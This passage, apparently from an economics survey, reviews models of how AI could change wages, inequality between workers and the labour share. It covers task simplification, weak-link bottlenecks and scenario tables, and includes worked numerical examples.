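In Freund and Mann's model, AI takes over some tasks and leaves the rest as hard as they were. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) also allow AI to make people more productive at a task and to simplify a task so that it needs less skill. Their model, estimated from the same American survey, allows prices to adjust, workers to change occupation and skills to develop on the job.

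In their moderate scenario for AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent, and the ratio between the wage at the 90th percentile and the wage at the 10th falls by 24 per cent. A ratio of 5, for example, would fall to 3.8. The gap in dollars could still grow. If the lower wage rose from $15 to $22.50 an hour, the higher one would rise from $75 to $85.50, and the gap would widen from $60 to $63.

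Simplification explains almost all of the fall in inequality, because it lets less skilled people do jobs that used to be closed to them. Automation and productivity gains produce most of the rise in average wages but barely change the distribution. In the model, simplification also lowers the return to skill, most of all for verbal skill, while mathematical and manual skills keep much of their value. Degrees in law, political science and philosophy lose value, and those in engineering and architecture gain. People also learn less from easier tasks, so average skill falls, which takes away some of the growth.

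In this model, the occupations that gain the most employment are often those whose relative pay falls most, for the same reason that taxi drivers' pay fell once satellite navigation could find the route.

The two models disagree about ability mainly because of simplification, so the size of that effect matters. Althoff and Reichardt asked several language models to judge how far AI simplifies each task, and found that the answers agreed with expert ratings, experiments and changes in job advertisements. But they also justify including simplification by citing the experiments in which weaker workers gained most. Those experiments mostly used tasks where a worker could accept the AI's answer unchanged, so they may overstate how much AI simplifies harder work.

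Althoff and Reichardt's main results assume that everyone uses AI, including less skilled workers. When they add a cost of adopting AI that is higher for less skilled workers, based on who uses it now, the ratio falls by 15 per cent instead of 24, and average wages rise by 0.3 per cent instead of 28. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, expects inequality among workers to rise because highly paid people have been the main adopters, as Zhao (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"*, a Chinese account of a talk at Harvard.

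### How income divides between labour and capital

The pay differences discussed so far are all between workers, but AI also changes the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones, McCrory and two co-authors (2026) calculate what three possible paths for AI would mean for the United States by 2030. They do not say how likely each path is.

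In the model, AI directly affects the tasks of workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62 per cent of all workers. It does not affect the tasks of other workers, such as electricians and carers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. For each scenario, the table shows the labour share and unemployment as levels, and all other results relative to the same year without AI.

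| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
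| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter, but workers as a whole earn slightly more than they would without AI. They receive 45 per cent of an economy that is 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Tabarrok (2026) stresses this point in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* because people often assume that a falling labour share means falling labour income. But there is a large transfer between the two groups of workers, and cognitive workers' combined income falls by 31 per cent.

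Workers outside the cognitive occupations gain because their tasks complement the ones AI does. As the economy gets richer, demand rises for wiring, building and care, and AI does none of this work in the model. Both groups start with the same wage, and in the extreme scenario the non-cognitive workers end up earning about 50 per cent more than cognitive workers who still have a job. In reality, software engineers earn much more than most electricians to begin with, so the same change might only narrow the gap between them.

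Capital receives so much of the gain partly because firms cannot build all the computers and data centres they need by 2030. The shortage raises the return on capital, which takes part of the gain that would otherwise go to wages. In the substantial scenario, the average wage rises by about 2 per cent, but it would rise by about 5.5 per cent if capital had time to adjust fully.

The model assumes that everyone within a group earns the same, which is an important limitation for studying returns to ability. Its scenarios could be right about average cognitive wages even if the best consultants gained and the rest lost more. The model also assumes that a laid-off consultant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. The scenarios leave out robots, which would threaten the group that gains in them.

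### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) ask how far automation can go before the tasks left to people hold back the whole economy. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, capital and labour are perfect substitutes within a task, and the tasks are complements. Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

The consequences are easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by:

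gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks automated without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Even unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3. Jones illustrates this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) by noting that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s had, but are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

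One can also deduce from the formula how income is divided, assuming that nobody changes occupation. Before automation, GDP is 100, and cognitive workers, other workers and the owners of capital each receive a third. Afterwards, GDP is 119. The automated work is so plentiful that it costs nothing, so other workers and the owners of capital split the whole 119 equally. Other workers' income rises from 33 to almost 60, a gain of 78 per cent, and cognitive workers' income falls to zero.

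Income therefore goes to the people who do the tasks machines cannot, and they need not be the most capable. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay with people for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A premium for ability would probably survive in negotiation and professional sport, because few people can do them well. But many people could learn to do care work, and its pay would fall back if displaced cognitive workers moved into it.

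More capable workers can still earn more within such a job, whereas the best programmer in the country would earn nothing from programming. If a carer earns $20 an hour and a colleague who is 10 per cent better earns $22, a 78 per cent rise brings their wages to $35.60 and $39.16. The gap grows from $2 to $3.56, while the ratio stays at 1.1.

In his lecture slides on the same subject, Jones calls "talented people" the scarce input and expects weak links to earn high returns. The high returns to weak links follow from the model, but the scarcity of talent does not, because workers in the model do not differ in talent. The slides' examples, radiologists and Uber drivers, fit the narrower claim that pay depends on whether AI does part of a job or all of it.

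#### How strong is the evidence for weak links?

The history of computers offers some support for a low elasticity. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of American business income paid to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. With an elasticity above one, the share should have risen. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour also find elasticities below one, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still.

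Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates are rougher. They calculate that 87 per cent of American productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks, because the same weak links would have limited the gains from better machines. The calculation depends on how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade, which they got from ChatGPT. If the true pace of automation were half as fast, the lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

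They simulate two paths for AI. If it continues the pattern of past automation, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

The long-run split of income between capital and workers depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, capital's share rises to 100 per cent. If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, capital's share falls towards zero. In the version based on past automation, growth in these two cases looks the same for about 75 years, so we might not be able to tell from the next few decades of data which case we are in.

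### How long a weak link lasts

High pay for a weak link gives firms a reason to remove it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this the first objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors would aim at the bottlenecks. In the example above, other workers' pay rises by 78 per cent, and so does the saving from automating an hour of their work.

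Coey adds that AI in software engineering is starting to resemble a digital worker, and that companies can create more of these workers by investing. A growing stock of them would ease the shortage of human labour that slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. He also thinks that people and machines may do the bottleneck tasks together, so better machines could raise human productivity in those tasks. The model leaves this out because it assigns each task to either people or machines.

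Jones and Tonetti's data provide a partial answer, because inventors had the same incentive to attack bottlenecks throughout the twentieth century, and the growth they achieved is already in the historical record. Coey replies that what inventors can do has changed in the last few years, so the record may be a poor guide. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built a model that would settle the question. Small changes to the existing model shift its results a good deal. An earlier version, from February 2026, put the gain in income by 2060 at 19 per cent instead of 13.

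The objection means that a capable person's high returns from a weak link may not last a career. The more AI companies can direct their research, the more it matters why a task is still a weak link. Tasks that are merely hard for current AI are obvious targets for that research, but tasks that customers want a person to do, such as playing professional sport, are much safer.

#### New methods

Firms can also work around a weak link. Suppose a flat is worthless without wiring, electricians are scarce, and a builder would pay one up to $10,000 to wire a flat. If a factory starts selling wall panels with the wiring built in for $4,000 a flat, no builder will pay an electrician more than $4,000, even though electricians are as skilled as before and nobody has automated their work.

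Substitution therefore becomes easier over time. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.3 only while the set of automated tasks stays fixed, and it rises once firms can switch more tasks to machines. They describe invention as finding new procedures for tasks that people have always done. For example, farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Each procedure has its own weak links, and the farmer uses the cheapest procedure.

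The change may come in jumps, as *Workflows and Automation* found for related tasks within a job. A scarce worker's pay could look safe for years and then fall quickly once a complete new method is ready.

#### New tasks

Invention can also make production more complicated. As in Kremer's model, whether a task is worth adding depends on how good a firm's workers are.

For example, suppose AI makes possible a version of a $100 product that would sell for 10 per cent more but needs two extra human tasks. If workers do each extra task at a quality of 0.99, the new version is worth $108 and the firm makes it. At a quality of 0.95, it is worth $99 and the firm keeps making the simple version. The break-even quality is about 0.953. Only the better team gains from the invention, by earning more from its skill.

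New methods therefore tend to lower the return to skill at an old weak link, while new tasks tend to raise the return to skill at the latest one. Benzell expects the effect of new tasks to be larger. Jones and Tonetti's simulations cannot test this forecast because their main model keeps the number of tasks fixed. They tried adding products that bring new tasks, but found that this complicated the model while giving many of the same predictions, and left it for later work.
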